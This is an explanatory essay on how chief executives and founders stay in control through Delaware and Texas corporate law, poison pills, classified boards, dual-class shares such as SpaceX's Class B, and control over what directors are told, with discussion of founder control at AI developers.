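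Laches could defeat the fund's challenge only because the court treated the agreement as voidable. A void act has no legal effect, and neither delay nor later approval can make it valid. A voidable act stands until someone successfully challenges it, and a challenger who waits too long or accepts the act loses the right to object. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that an agreement is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result. Reed Smith's *Moelis Reversed* points out that Moelis could have put his vetoes in the charter, so the agreement was merely voidable.

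By then section 122(18) had settled much of the argument in favour of such vetoes. The section took effect on August 1, 2024, but did not apply to pending cases, so the old law still governed the Moelis appeal (DLA Piper, 2026). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) expects the ruling to make it harder to attack an agreement as invalid on its face. Shareholders can still challenge a particular use of a veto, but in practice a disclosed veto becomes safer for a chief executive with every year that nobody sues over it.

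### Classified boards, pills and notice rules

A classified board usually has three groups of directors, one of which stands for election each year. On a board of nine, challengers who win every contested seat hold three seats after the first annual meeting and six after the second. Annual meetings can be up to 13 months apart, and few bidders will keep an offer open that long, according to *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016). A chief executive whose allies hold the other six seats after the first meeting can expect at least another year in the job.

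Directors cannot give themselves the protection of a classified board. Section 141(d) requires that it be established in the charter, an initial bylaw or a bylaw that the shareholders adopt. Founders can easily arrange this before they sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has provided for a classified board in the future.

Boards can adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote, often within a day. If any investor's stake passes a set threshold, the pill gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares at a steep discount. Suppose an investor owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and the holders of the other 80 each buy one new share for every share they own. The company then has 180 shares, and the investor's stake falls from 20% to about 11%. Investors almost never cross the threshold, so the pill effectively caps how much one investor can own.

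A pill with a 15% threshold stops a challenger from buying enough votes to replace the board, but someone with a 14% stake can still ask other shareholders to vote the board out. Some pills also add together the shares of investors who cooperate, which can discourage them from discussing a chief executive they all want to replace.

Advance-notice bylaws require shareholders to name their board candidates, and supply information about them, weeks or months before a meeting. Courts generally accept these bylaws in principle because directors need time to assess candidates. But the board writes the nomination form and sets the meeting date. In *Lerman v. Diagnostic Data* (1980), a bylaw required 70 days' notice and the board announced the meeting only 63 days ahead, so no challenger could comply. The Court of Chancery held the bylaw inequitable in those circumstances.

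### How the courts' tests developed

The *Lerman* decision rested on a principle from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971). In *Schnell*, directors facing a difficult contest for their seats moved the annual meeting to an earlier date and a more remote place. Their main defence was that the statute and the bylaws allowed both changes. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed, but held that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible", and restored the original date because the directors had used their powers to keep themselves in office.

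The *Schnell* principle deals with selfish directors, but directors may also obstruct a vote because they sincerely believe that the challengers would ruin the company, as in *Blasius Industries v. Atlas* (1988). Atlas had a classified board with seven directors, and its charter allowed up to fifteen. Blasius, a shareholder, asked the other shareholders to enlarge the board to fifteen and elect eight new members, a majority. The directors quickly added two seats and filled them with people friendly to management, which left only six seats open, too few for a majority.

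Chancellor Allen found that the Atlas directors had acted in good faith, since they thought Blasius's plan to pay out borrowed money could bankrupt the company. He still ruled against them. A board that acts mainly to frustrate a shareholder vote must show a "compelling justification", and he held that directors cannot meet that standard by claiming to know better than the shareholders who should run the company.

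Judges use a different test for defences against takeovers. In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), Mesa offered cash for enough shares to gain control of Unocal, an oil company, and planned to pay the remaining shareholders in risky debt. Shareholders who thought the price too low might have sold anyway for fear of getting the debt instead. Unocal's board offered to buy back stock at a higher price from everyone except Mesa, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld this defence.

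Under the *Unocal* test, the core of enhanced scrutiny, directors must show that they had reasonable grounds to see a danger to the company and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. A response fails if it is coercive, meaning that it forces shareholders into a decision, or preclusive, meaning that it leaves challengers no realistic chance of success. The test reverses the usual presumption in the directors' favour because they may be protecting their own jobs.

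The test can still leave a board with considerable power. In 2010 Air Products made a hostile bid for Airgas, another industrial gas company, and eventually raised it to $70 a share. Airgas had both a pill and a classified board. Air Products won three of the nine seats at that year's annual meeting, but once its nominees joined the board, they agreed with the other directors that $70 was too low. Air Products asked the Court of Chancery to order Airgas to withdraw the pill.

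In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), Chancellor Chandler refused to order Airgas to drop its poison pill. He wrote that he thought the pill had served its purpose, since shareholders had all the information they needed, but that precedent bound him. He found that the defences were not preclusive because Air Products could run candidates again at the next annual meeting and win a majority of the board. Air Products dropped its bid instead. In 2015 Airgas agreed to sell itself to Air Liquide for $143 a share, which supports the directors' view that Air Products had offered too little. But a board with worse judgment would have had the same power to hold out.

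Courts have been less willing to uphold poison pills that target criticism of management. In March 2020, the board of Williams Companies, a pipeline operator, adopted a pill with a threshold of only 5% and a very broad definition of cooperation between shareholders. No bidder had appeared, but the directors were worried about activist investors in general. In 2021 the Court of Chancery struck the pill down as a disproportionate response to a hypothetical threat.

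The *Blasius* and *Unocal* tests overlapped whenever a fight over control involved a vote. In *MM Companies v. Liquid Audio* (2003), the directors enlarged the board from five to seven to keep a challenger who was about to win seats from gaining control. The Delaware Supreme Court blocked the expansion by applying the *Blasius* standard within the *Unocal* test. Boards nearly always lost once a judge demanded the compelling justification that *Blasius* required, so judges who thought a board had behaved sensibly looked for reasons not to apply the standard.

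### *Coster v. UIP* and the present test

*Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (Seitz, 2023) combined the tests into one. Co-founder Steven Schwat and Marion Coster, who inherited her stake from her late husband, each owned half of UIP, a real estate services company in Washington. They could not agree on directors, so Schwat and two executives stayed on the board. Coster asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian with full control of the company. Before the court could decide, the board sold a one-third stake to Peter Bonnell, a long-serving executive and one of the three directors. The sale cut Coster's share from a half to a third and ended the deadlock, which removed her grounds for a custodian.

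Bonnell paid $41,289.67 for the shares, based on a valuation of $123,869 for the whole company. Coster had presented a valuation of $7.3 million the previous year. The trial court found the price entirely fair and ended its review there. In 2021 the Supreme Court sent the case back, because a fair price does not settle whether the directors sold the shares to keep control.

When the trial court reconsidered the case, it found that the directors had mixed motives. They wanted to weaken Coster's position, but also to reward Bonnell with shares the company had long promised him and to avoid a custodian. Many of UIP's contracts let the other party withdraw if a custodian took over, which the judge regarded as a threat to the company's existence. The Supreme Court upheld the sale in 2023.

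Under the test that Seitz set out, the directors have the burden of proof whenever they interfere with an election of directors or with a shareholder vote in a contest for control:

- They must show a real threat to an important corporate interest, and their motives must be proper rather than selfish or disloyal. Believing that they know what is best for shareholders does not count as a threat.
- They must show that their response was reasonable, went no further than the threat required, and neither deprived shareholders of a vote nor coerced them to vote a particular way.

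The sale to Bonnell passed the part of the test about depriving shareholders of a vote because Coster, with a third of the shares, could join Bonnell and outvote Schwat. That is a generous view of her position, since Bonnell had sat on the board that diluted her. A termination right in a customer's contract helped justify diluting Coster, who had owned half the company, so a board that signs many such contracts may later be able to cite them as a reason to resist removal. The court called the circumstances exceptional, which limits how far other boards can rely on the result.

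Courts apply the same approach to advance-notice bylaws. Seitz cites with approval a 2022 case in which Lee Enterprises, a newspaper company, rejected an investor's candidates because the nomination did not follow its bylaws. The board won because the rules were long-standing, clear and easy to meet. AIM ImmunoTech, a small drug company, lost in 2024 after its board rewrote its notice rules during a fight with a group of shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had adopted the new rules for an improper purpose and refused to enforce them.

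### A share issue on the eve of a vote

Suppose a company has 100 million shares with one vote each and an unclassified board of five, three of whom are loyal to the chief executive. Investors with 54 million shares tell the board that they are about to remove those three by written consent. That evening the three approve the sale of 20 million new shares to a fund that has promised to vote with them. Removal now needs more than 60 million of the 120 million votes, and the investors hold only 45%.

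The sale interferes with a vote in a contest for control, so the directors must justify it, even if the fund paid a fair price. They tell the court that the company needed cash. A judge would want to know when they first discussed raising money and whether they approached anyone besides the fund. If those discussions began only after the investors wrote, the need for cash would look like a pretext. Arguing that the investors would appoint a worse chief executive would not help the directors.

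Even if the need was real, the directors could have borrowed the money, offered the new shares to all shareholders in proportion, or sold nonvoting shares. The fund's promise to vote with the board is particularly damaging because it brings in no money. The investors might still win if the holders of just over 6 million of the other 46 million old shares joined them, so the sale may not be preclusive, but it goes further than a cash shortage requires. A court would very probably cancel the shares. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), Allen likewise prohibited a board from using a share issue to defeat a written-consent campaign.

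Now suppose the company would run out of cash within days, no lender would help, and the fund insisted on voting shares but agreed to cast its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. The fund would cast 54% of its 20 million votes, or 10.8 million, for removal, bringing the total to 64.8 million out of 120 million. That is still 54%, so the three directors would lose their seats. A court would probably let this sale stand.

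The directors of a public benefit corporation might claim that challengers would abandon its public purpose, and that this purpose is an important corporate interest. Delaware courts do not appear to have decided whether abandoning the purpose would count as a threat, or whether the directors would only be claiming to know better than the shareholders.

### Removal by surprise

A board that wants to dismiss a chief executive who controls most of the votes has a strong reason to keep its plan secret. A chief executive who learns of the plan can replace the directors before they meet.

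*Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002) concerned SpectruMedix, a small maker of scientific instruments. Joseph Adlerstein was its founder, chairman and chief executive, and his shares carried enough votes to remove the other two directors by written consent. In July 2001, when the company was short of money, those two directors arranged for an outside investor to buy new shares with majority voting power and take over as chief executive. They did not tell Adlerstein about the plan until the board meeting, where they outvoted him, issued the shares and dismissed him.

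The Court of Chancery undid everything the board had done at the meeting. Directors do not always have to disclose an agenda in advance, and the plan might have been good for the company. But Adlerstein had the legal power to stop the plan, and his colleagues kept it secret so that he could not use that power before they took it away.

*Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014) turned out differently. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro Development, a Texas software company, and held a majority of its common stock, but outside investors with preferred shares also had seats on the board. In November 2012 the other directors dismissed him as chief executive without warning at the end of a regular board meeting. Klaassen claimed they had deceived him about what the meeting would cover. He then helped with the handover and negotiated over a new role at the company, and he did not go to court until the following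 June.

The Delaware Supreme Court let the dismissal stand. It held that a director needs no advance notice of what a regular meeting will discuss, even if the subject is that director's own dismissal as an officer. It also held that a decision that directors obtain by unfair deception is voidable rather than void, and overruled *Adlerstein* to the extent that it suggested otherwise. Because Klaassen, a founder, had accepted the decision for months, he could no longer challenge it. The same distinction between void and voidable acts later protected Ken Moelis's vetoes.

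The cases differ in two ways. Adlerstein lost his voting control at the same meeting as his job, while Allegro's board left Klaassen's shares alone, so he could still use whatever votes he had against the directors. Adlerstein also sued soon after the meeting, while Klaassen cooperated before suing. The trial court's opinion in *Klaassen*, which Seitz quotes, accepts that a loyal board may oppose or even dilute a controlling shareholder to protect the company. But a board that plans to do so in secret risks having a judge reverse its action.

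A chief executive who lacks the votes to remove directors has much weaker grounds for complaint than one who has them. Sam Altman was in that position when OpenAI's board dismissed him without warning in November 2023. Outright deception can still invalidate a board's decision, whoever is deceived. In *Bäcker v. Palisades* (2021), two directors misled a third into attending a meeting because they needed him to make a quorum. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the board's actions at that meeting were invalid, even though the directors may have followed every formal rule.

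## Founder control through special voting shares

A founder who holds enough supervoting shares, which carry more votes each than the shares sold to the public, cannot lose a shareholder vote and so does not need defenses such as poison pills and classified boards. The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX controlled elections from the start, so courts rarely have a defensive act to review at these companies.

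### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a company has 1,100 shares. The founder owns 101, with ten votes each, and investors own the other 999, with one vote each. The founder casts 1,010 votes against 999 and elects every director with 9.2% of the shares. With ten votes a share, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%, because at exactly one eleventh the two sides have equal votes. With twenty votes a share, the founder would need about 4.8%.

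A founder needs more shares to hold a majority of the votes if other insiders also own supervoting shares. For example, if a founder owns 12% of the shares and early investors own 8%, all with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 80% with one vote each, the founder has 120 of 280 votes, or 43%. But supervoting shares usually turn into ordinary shares when their holder sells them. Once the early investors have sold, the founder has 120 of 208 votes, or 58%, without buying any shares. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) describes this process at Facebook, now Meta, where voting power became concentrated as early investors sold.

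Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes, according to a headline that Fortune ran alongside Garfinkle and Oreskovic's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up* (2026). If each of his shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one, he would have just under 60% of the votes, so he must own nearly all of the supervoting stock. Meta's directors could still dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect new directors who would reappoint him.

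Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes, which lets it pay employees and raise money without diluting its founders' control. In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly more than half of the votes with about 6% of the shares. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has almost no votes, so the founders' shares do not protect him from dismissal. He may be easier to remove than the head of a company with dispersed shareholders, because Page and Brin could make that decision themselves.

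### SpaceX and the clause about Elon Musk

SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI developer, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Press figures for Musk's voting power range from 79% to 85%. The 79% figure comes from accounts of a confidential draft, which three public pension officials cited in May (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*). The first public filing gave 85.1%, according to investingLive (2026).

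The final prospectus put the figure at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks handling the sale used their full option to buy extra shares, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) confirms that they did, so the figure was 82.3% on the day the sale closed.

Musk would be hard to outvote even if every share had one vote. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft of the prospectus, values 3% of the company at about $53 billion, which implies about 13.1 billion shares in total at $135 each. Musk owns about 6.1 billion of them, or roughly 46%, excluding his options. Some shareholders never vote, so a 46% holder would win almost any election. The ten-vote shares, known as Class B, matter mainly because they would let him keep control after selling most of his stake.

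SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the charter in force since June 15, 2026, lets Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of nine. Only Class B holders can remove those five. Holders of Class A, the public's shares, vote with Class B holders on the other four, and Musk currently has enough votes to choose them too.

A separate clause provides that Musk shall serve as chairman and chief executive if he is willing. Removing him from either post or from the board requires a majority of the Class B votes, as well as any required board approval. Lucian Bebchuk, the Harvard law professor whose entrenchment index appeared earlier, told Wang and Binnie that the provision is uncommon because controllers usually rely on their power to replace the board.

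The clause protects Musk from a surprise dismissal, which the power to replace directors would not do. Allegro's directors could dismiss Eldon Klaassen by surprise even though he held most of the common stock. A vote by SpaceX's directors to dismiss Musk would have no effect until he agreed to it.

Both the clause and the right to elect 51% of the board last as long as any Class B share exists, and a majority of Class B controls both, however small the class becomes. According to the first public filing, Musk held 93.6% of Class B, and others held roughly 0.4 billion Class B shares. He could sell all his Class A shares and more than 90% of his Class B shares and still hold a majority of Class B. He would then own about 3% of the company and cast about a fifth of the general vote, but he would still choose a majority of the directors and could veto his own dismissal.

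SpaceX warns investors that another holder of Class B could gain control if Musk sold more than that. But nobody can easily build a rival stake, because Class B shares become Class A when their owner sells them to an outsider, and the company may issue new ones only to Musk or to the relatives and entities he may transfer his own shares to.

Relatives, family companies and trusts can receive Class B shares with their extra votes and pass them on in the same way. The charter sets no end date for the extra votes. The removal clause protects only Musk by name, so his heirs could inherit the power to choose most of the board but not his personal veto.

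### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent of management. It also requires independent directors to set executives' pay and choose board candidates. A "controlled company", in which one person or a group acting together holds more than half of the votes for directors, may opt out of these rules, but federal rules still require it to have an independent audit committee. SpaceX intends to use some of the Nasdaq exemptions.

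The exemption does not give Musk any votes, and independent directors whom he could replace would not be able to overrule him for long. But they could question his plans, refuse to approve a deal between SpaceX and one of his other companies, and record their objections for a court to read. SpaceX has several relationships with those companies, including joint projects with Tesla, and its charter allows Musk to take many business opportunities elsewhere.

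### What Texas incorporation changes

Texas law gives other shareholders fewer ways to challenge how Musk uses his votes, though it does not add to those votes. Since 2025 Texas has let a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they can sue on its behalf. SpaceX's bylaws require the full 3%, about $53 billion of stock. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that the investor who sued over Musk's 2018 pay at Tesla, then a Delaware company, owned nine shares. A federal district court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas corporation, but SpaceX acknowledges that further challenges are possible.

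Shareholders who meet the threshold then face a business judgment rule that Texas has written into statute. A plaintiff must rebut the rule's presumption in the directors' favour and also prove that a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law.

The Texas presumption, as SpaceX describes it, covers any action on the company's business. Shareholders may therefore have to prove serious wrongdoing even when directors interfere with a vote in order to keep control, whereas Delaware would put the burden on the directors.

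The bylaws also limit what shareholders can put to a vote. To make a proposal, a shareholder must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must seek the support of holders of at least 67% of the votes. Nominations of directors are exempt, but this is of little use to other shareholders while Musk can elect the whole board.

Shareholders must bring their disputes to the Texas Business Court and give up their right to a jury. If a court's final ruling is not to send a case there, the case goes to arbitration. The bylaws prohibit class actions in either forum. The ban affects small investors most, since few would pay for a lawsuit on their own.

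### The pension funds' objection and the company's defence

The officials who wrote to SpaceX on May 13 were the New York City and New York State comptrollers and the chief executive of CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund. Their funds manage more than $1 trillion. Levine and colleagues called the reported plan the most management-friendly structure ever brought to American public markets at that scale. They asked SpaceX to:

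- give every share one vote, or end the extra votes within seven years;
- drop the requirement for Musk's consent to his own removal;
- have a majority-independent board, with separate people as chairman and chief executive;
- drop mandatory arbitration and the 3% threshold for lawsuits;
- let independent directors and unaffiliated shareholders decide on major deals with Musk's other companies.

They worked from press reports, and the final arbitration rule is narrower than they feared because disputes go to the Texas court first. But the extra votes still have no end date, and SpaceX kept the removal clause, the combined posts and the 3% threshold.

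A pension fund that tracks a market index will own SpaceX shares once the index includes them, whatever the fund's managers think of the company's charter. This is the hardest objection for defenders of founder control to answer, because they argue that nobody has to buy the shares. The fund could stop tracking the index, but that would be a costly way to object to one company's voting rules.

SpaceX did not answer Reuters' questions about the clause, so any defence of it has to come from the prospectus. In it, the company describes Musk as "a driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success" and says that a successor with his skills could be hard to find and that his large stake gives him a reason to want the company to succeed. These are good reasons for a board to keep him, but they do not explain why the directors should be unable to remove him if he became unfit.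 SpaceX also tells investors that he does not work for the company full time.

Musk has argued for weaker control at Tesla, which has a single class of shares. Mint reports that on an earnings call in July 2025, he said he wanted enough control to steer the company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

### Who counts as a controlling stockholder in Delaware

In Delaware, where Meta and Alphabet are incorporated, a shareholder who controls a company owes it fiduciary duties even without holding any office. Judges used to decide case by case who had control. In March 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which added a definition to section 144 of the Delaware Code. A person is a controlling stockholder if they:

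- hold a majority of the votes for directors;
- have the right to choose a majority of the board; or
- hold at least a third of the votes and have enough managerial authority to match the power of a majority holder.

Zuckerberg meets the definition of a controller through his votes alone. Page and Brin each have about a quarter of Alphabet's votes, so they count as controllers only if they have an agreement or understanding to act together.

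The new law also made it easier for a controller to do business with the company. Under earlier case law, a controller who wanted to avoid a full review of a deal's fairness needed the approval of both independent directors and the unaffiliated shareholders. Now either is enough, except when the controller is buying out the other shareholders. Controllers also no longer owe damages for carelessness. Shareholders argued that the law unconstitutionally took power away from the Court of Chancery, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026).

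These rules mostly concern deals, and they do not require controllers to vote for their own removal. Shareholders may generally vote in their own interest. The Court of Chancery limited this freedom in *Sears Hometown* (2024), where Eddie Lampert, the controlling shareholder, removed two directors and changed the bylaws to block a liquidation that the board's independent directors favoured. Laster, the judge, held that controllers who use their votes to change a company's course must not harm it knowingly or through gross negligence. He found that Lampert had met this standard because Lampert sincerely believed the liquidation would destroy value. A founder who replaces directors to keep his job would have to defend his motives in the same way, at least in Delaware.

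### Control without the votes

In 2018, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk worth up to about $56 billion. Musk then owned only 21.9% of the stock, but in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), Chancellor McCormick of the Court of Chancery held that he had controlled Tesla, at least for the purposes of this deal.

McCormick found that Musk controlled the deal because he had the largest stake, was both chairman and chief executive, and had close personal and business ties to the directors who negotiated with him. She also found that Tesla depended on him so heavily that its directors did not bargain as they would have with another manager. The defendants therefore had to prove that the deal was fair. The shareholders' approval did not shift that burden, since Tesla had not properly told them about the directors' ties to Musk. McCormick cancelled the whole plan.

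The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that remedy on December 19, 2025 and restored the pay. It held that cancelling the plan was improper and awarded only $1 in nominal damages. Levine and colleagues point out that the justices acknowledged "varying views" on liability and did not rule on whether Musk had controlled the board. The appeal therefore neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's account of control.

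Senate Bill 21 has largely closed off that route. A manager with 21.9% of the votes falls below the one-third minimum, however much the directors defer to him. But a chief executive who falls outside the legal definition may still have the influence McCormick described. Economists use the term "real authority" for effective control over a decision that formally belongs to someone else. Such authority matters more at a developer such as OpenAI, whose chief executive has no supervoting shares, than at Meta or SpaceX.

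### The case for founder control

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) makes the best-known case for founder control. Its premise is that a founder may see value in a plan that investors have no way to verify. Suppose a founder owns 15% of a company worth 100 and believes a new plan would raise its value to 200, while investors think the plan would cut it to 60. Directors who answer to those investors will stop the plan, even if everyone is honest and competent.

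Control lets the founder go ahead with a plan. If the founder is right, the other shareholders receive 85 of the extra 100, because they own 85 percent of the shares and every share gains equally. Goshen and Hamdani conclude that founders may want control to carry out their vision, not just to take money from investors. Buyers who know the founder will have the last word can price the shares accordingly.

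Founder control also protects a founder whose plan is bad, and investors who cannot judge the plan cannot tell when this is happening. In the example, the other shareholders would lose 34. Goshen and Hamdani accept this risk as part of the bargain, provided the law stops founders from enriching themselves at the other shareholders' expense. That protection is weaker at SpaceX, where few shareholders own enough stock to bring a derivative suit.

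### The case against control that never expires

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) object to founder control that has no end date, even if the founder is the best leader when the company first sells shares. A founder's advantage tends to shrink as the business changes, and someone who was the best choice at 35 may not be at 65. Founders also often sell shares while keeping their votes, so their own mistakes cost them less and less.

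Bebchuk and Kastiel also argue that founders will not give up control when it stops being useful. If ending it would raise a company's value from 100 to 120, a founder who owns 10% of the shares and values being in charge at 5 would gain 2 and lose 5. The founder would refuse, although shareholders as a whole would gain 20. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want charters to end the extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the founder vote to extend them.

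An expiry date on special voting shares could interrupt a project that needs twenty years, and the shareholders who vote on an extension may be the same people who could not see the project's value. This objection is somewhat persuasive for rockets and AI. But by the expiry date, investors would have ten or fifteen years of the founder's decisions to judge, which they did not have when the company went public.

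The evidence on company value mostly supports an expiry date for special voting shares. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, compares companies that have two classes of shares with similar companies that have one. The two-class companies start out with higher valuations on average, but the advantage disappears within roughly six to nine years of listing. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, also find that such companies lose value relative to others as they mature, and that their profit margins and innovation weaken.

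In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies whose extra votes last forever with those whose extra votes expire. Seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent extra votes traded at a substantial discount to the others. The permanent votes may not be the cause, because founders choose whether to accept an expiry date, and those who accept one may differ in other ways. The discount is also an average and may not hold for every company. Alphabet, public since 2004, and Meta, public since 2012, are among the most valuable companies in the world, though nobody can know what they would be worth under other control.

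### When the harm falls on outsiders

Both sides of this debate count gains and losses to shareholders, but an AI developer's mistakes could also harm people who own none of its shares. Suppose releasing a new system has a 90% chance of adding 100 to the company's value and a 10% chance of doing 2,000 of damage to the public, none of which the company has to pay for. The expected gain to shareholders is 90 and the expected harm to everyone else is 200. A founder with 15% of the shares expects to gain 13.5 from the release, and so has a financial reason to go ahead.

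Giving every share one vote would not solve this problem, because the other shareholders also expect to gain. It could make things worse, because a founder who cares about the public can hold the system back, lose 13.5 and keep the job, while directors who depend on investors' votes might lose their seats for the same decision. This is the best argument for founder control at an AI developer, and it holds even if the founder knows no more than investors about the business.

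Special voting shares protect a reckless founder just as effectively as a responsible one. Investors can limit their exposure to a reckless founder by owning many companies, and they cannot lose more than they paid for their shares, but the public has neither protection. Goshen and Hamdani's point about consent does not apply to people outside the company, who never agreed to the founder's control and do not share in the gains. Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry that a founder's judgment may fade is also more serious for the public, because some public harms may be permanent, while shareholders can sometimes recover from a bad decade.

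On balance, the case for founder control is weaker when outsiders bear the harm. The public benefit depends on the founder's character staying good, and a clause like SpaceX's prevents anyone from acting if it does not. A company can protect careful decisions from investors' pressure without giving the manager personal protection. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and is selling only one, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. One special class belongs to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

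## Control over what the board knows

Trustees with no financial stake in a company can choose directors who are willing to dismiss its chief executive, but those directors will still learn most of what they know about the company from the chief executive. Outside directors, who do not work for the company, usually have other careers, and most boards meet fewer than ten times a year. They read papers prepared by the executives' staff and hear from the employees the executives bring to meetings. They may spend an hour on a subject that has occupied a team for months. A chief executive who also chairs the board largely decides what the directors discuss.

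Part of the difficulty of removing a manager is finding out what the manager has done. A chief executive who makes this harder is also harder to dismiss, and the directors may not notice because they see no reason to act. Special shares and severance terms appear in documents that people can check, but outsiders rarely learn what executives didn't tell the board.

### How executives keep things from directors

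The simplest way for an executive to control what the board knows is to leave things out. In September 2018 Richard Stollmeyer, the founder and chief executive of the gym and salon software company Mindbody, told his directors over dinner that he had met Vista, a private equity firm. According to Valihura (2024), in *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation*, he did not tell them that he had talked to an investment banker about a possible sale, or that he had told Vista he wanted to find a good home for the company and expected to stay only two or three more years. Not knowing this, the directors asked him to keep them informed and not to let the talks go too far.

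Executives can also present the facts so late that directors have no time to test them. In 1980 the chief executive of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker and called a board meeting at a day's notice. The directors heard a short talk, had no written summary of the deal and approved it in about two hours. H2O's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (reprise)* (2025) notes that nobody asked what the company was worth. In a 1985 ruling reprinted in H2O's *The Duty of Care*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not an informed business judgment and found the directors liable. The following year Delaware began to allow charter clauses that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, so directors today risk much less by deciding in a hurry.

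Selective briefing means telling some directors and not others, and advisers and directors can do it as well as executives. Laster describes an example at PLX, a chip maker. A possible buyer told the company's banker, Deutsche Bank, that it would soon be ready to make an offer, and mentioned a price equivalent to $6.53 a share. The bank told one director, Eric Singer, and the two kept it from the other directors and management.

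A chief executive can get a similar result by talking to directors one at a time. Each may hear a slightly different account, and the last may hear that the others already agree. No single conversation has to contain an obvious lie, and directors will discover the differences only if they compare what they were told.

Some companies require employees to go through the chief executive's office before they contact a director. Even without such a rule, employees may hesitate to go to the board because the chief executive has power over their pay. Hollinger International, which owned the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*, was an extreme case. Strine (2004), in *Hollinger International v. Black*, found that most of its top executives worked for, and owned shares in, a private company controlled by its chairman and chief executive, Conrad Black. The people best placed to warn the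 outside directors about Black therefore depended on him both as employees and as shareholders.

Directors who distrust management can hire their own advisers, unless management has chosen those too. In 1988 the publisher Macmillan set up a committee of outside directors to judge a restructuring that would have given its managers control of part of the company. Moore (1989) recounts in *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc* that the chief executive picked the committee's members. Lazard had spent more than 500 hours working on the plan with management before the committee hired it as financial adviser, and nobody told the committee about this work. One outside director testified that he would have had serious doubts about Lazard's independence if he had known.

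### What executives must tell the board

Macmillan's managers later behaved worse, and their conduct led to the leading Delaware case on executives' duty of candour towards the board. The chief executive, Edward Evans, and the president, William Reilly, wanted to sell the company to the investment firm KKR, in a deal that would give senior managers up to 20% of the new company. The publisher Robert Maxwell was bidding against KKR. On September 26, 1988, after advisers told Evans what each side had offered, he telephoned KKR and passed on Maxwell's price.

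Evans chaired the board meeting the next day. The banker who had run the auction assured the directors that both bidders had been given an equal chance. Evans and Reilly knew this was false but said nothing. The board accepted KKR's bid and gave it an option to buy several of Macmillan's best businesses, which was meant to deter higher offers.

Moore, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, called this silence "a fraud upon the board" and struck down the option. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on their officers' reports, but it presumes that those reports are accurate and complete. If people who stand to gain deceive the board, its decision loses legal protection, and innocent parties harmed by the decision can ask a court to cancel it.

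The court also blamed the directors, who had let Evans's advisers run a sale in which Evans was on one side. The directors learned about the telephone call only because KKR disclosed it in a securities filing, and they then decided that it made no difference. Maxwell conceded that the call would probably never have come out without the integrity of KKR's lawyers.

Executives owe the same candour when they also control the votes. Black's holding company had 72.8% of Hollinger International's votes, though his economic stake was only about 15%. In 2003 a shareholder's letter led the board to investigate payments to Black and other executives. Black agreed to step down as chief executive and to lead a search for the best deal for all shareholders. At the same time he began secret talks to sell his holding company, and with it control of Hollinger, to the Barclay brothers, who wanted the *Telegraph*.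 He had never shown the board their letters offering to buy the newspaper.

Strine held that Black had breached his duty of loyalty by hiding the offer, misleading the other directors and using the company's confidential information for himself. He blocked the sale and cancelled bylaws, passed with Black's votes, that would have stopped the independent directors from responding. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision on April 19, 2005, according to Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005). Strine added that if Black had not signed the agreement, he would probably have been free to tell the board that he opposed selling the newspaper and preferred to sell his own stake. The duty of candour therefore leaves a controller's votes intact but gives directors the chance to respond before the controller uses them.

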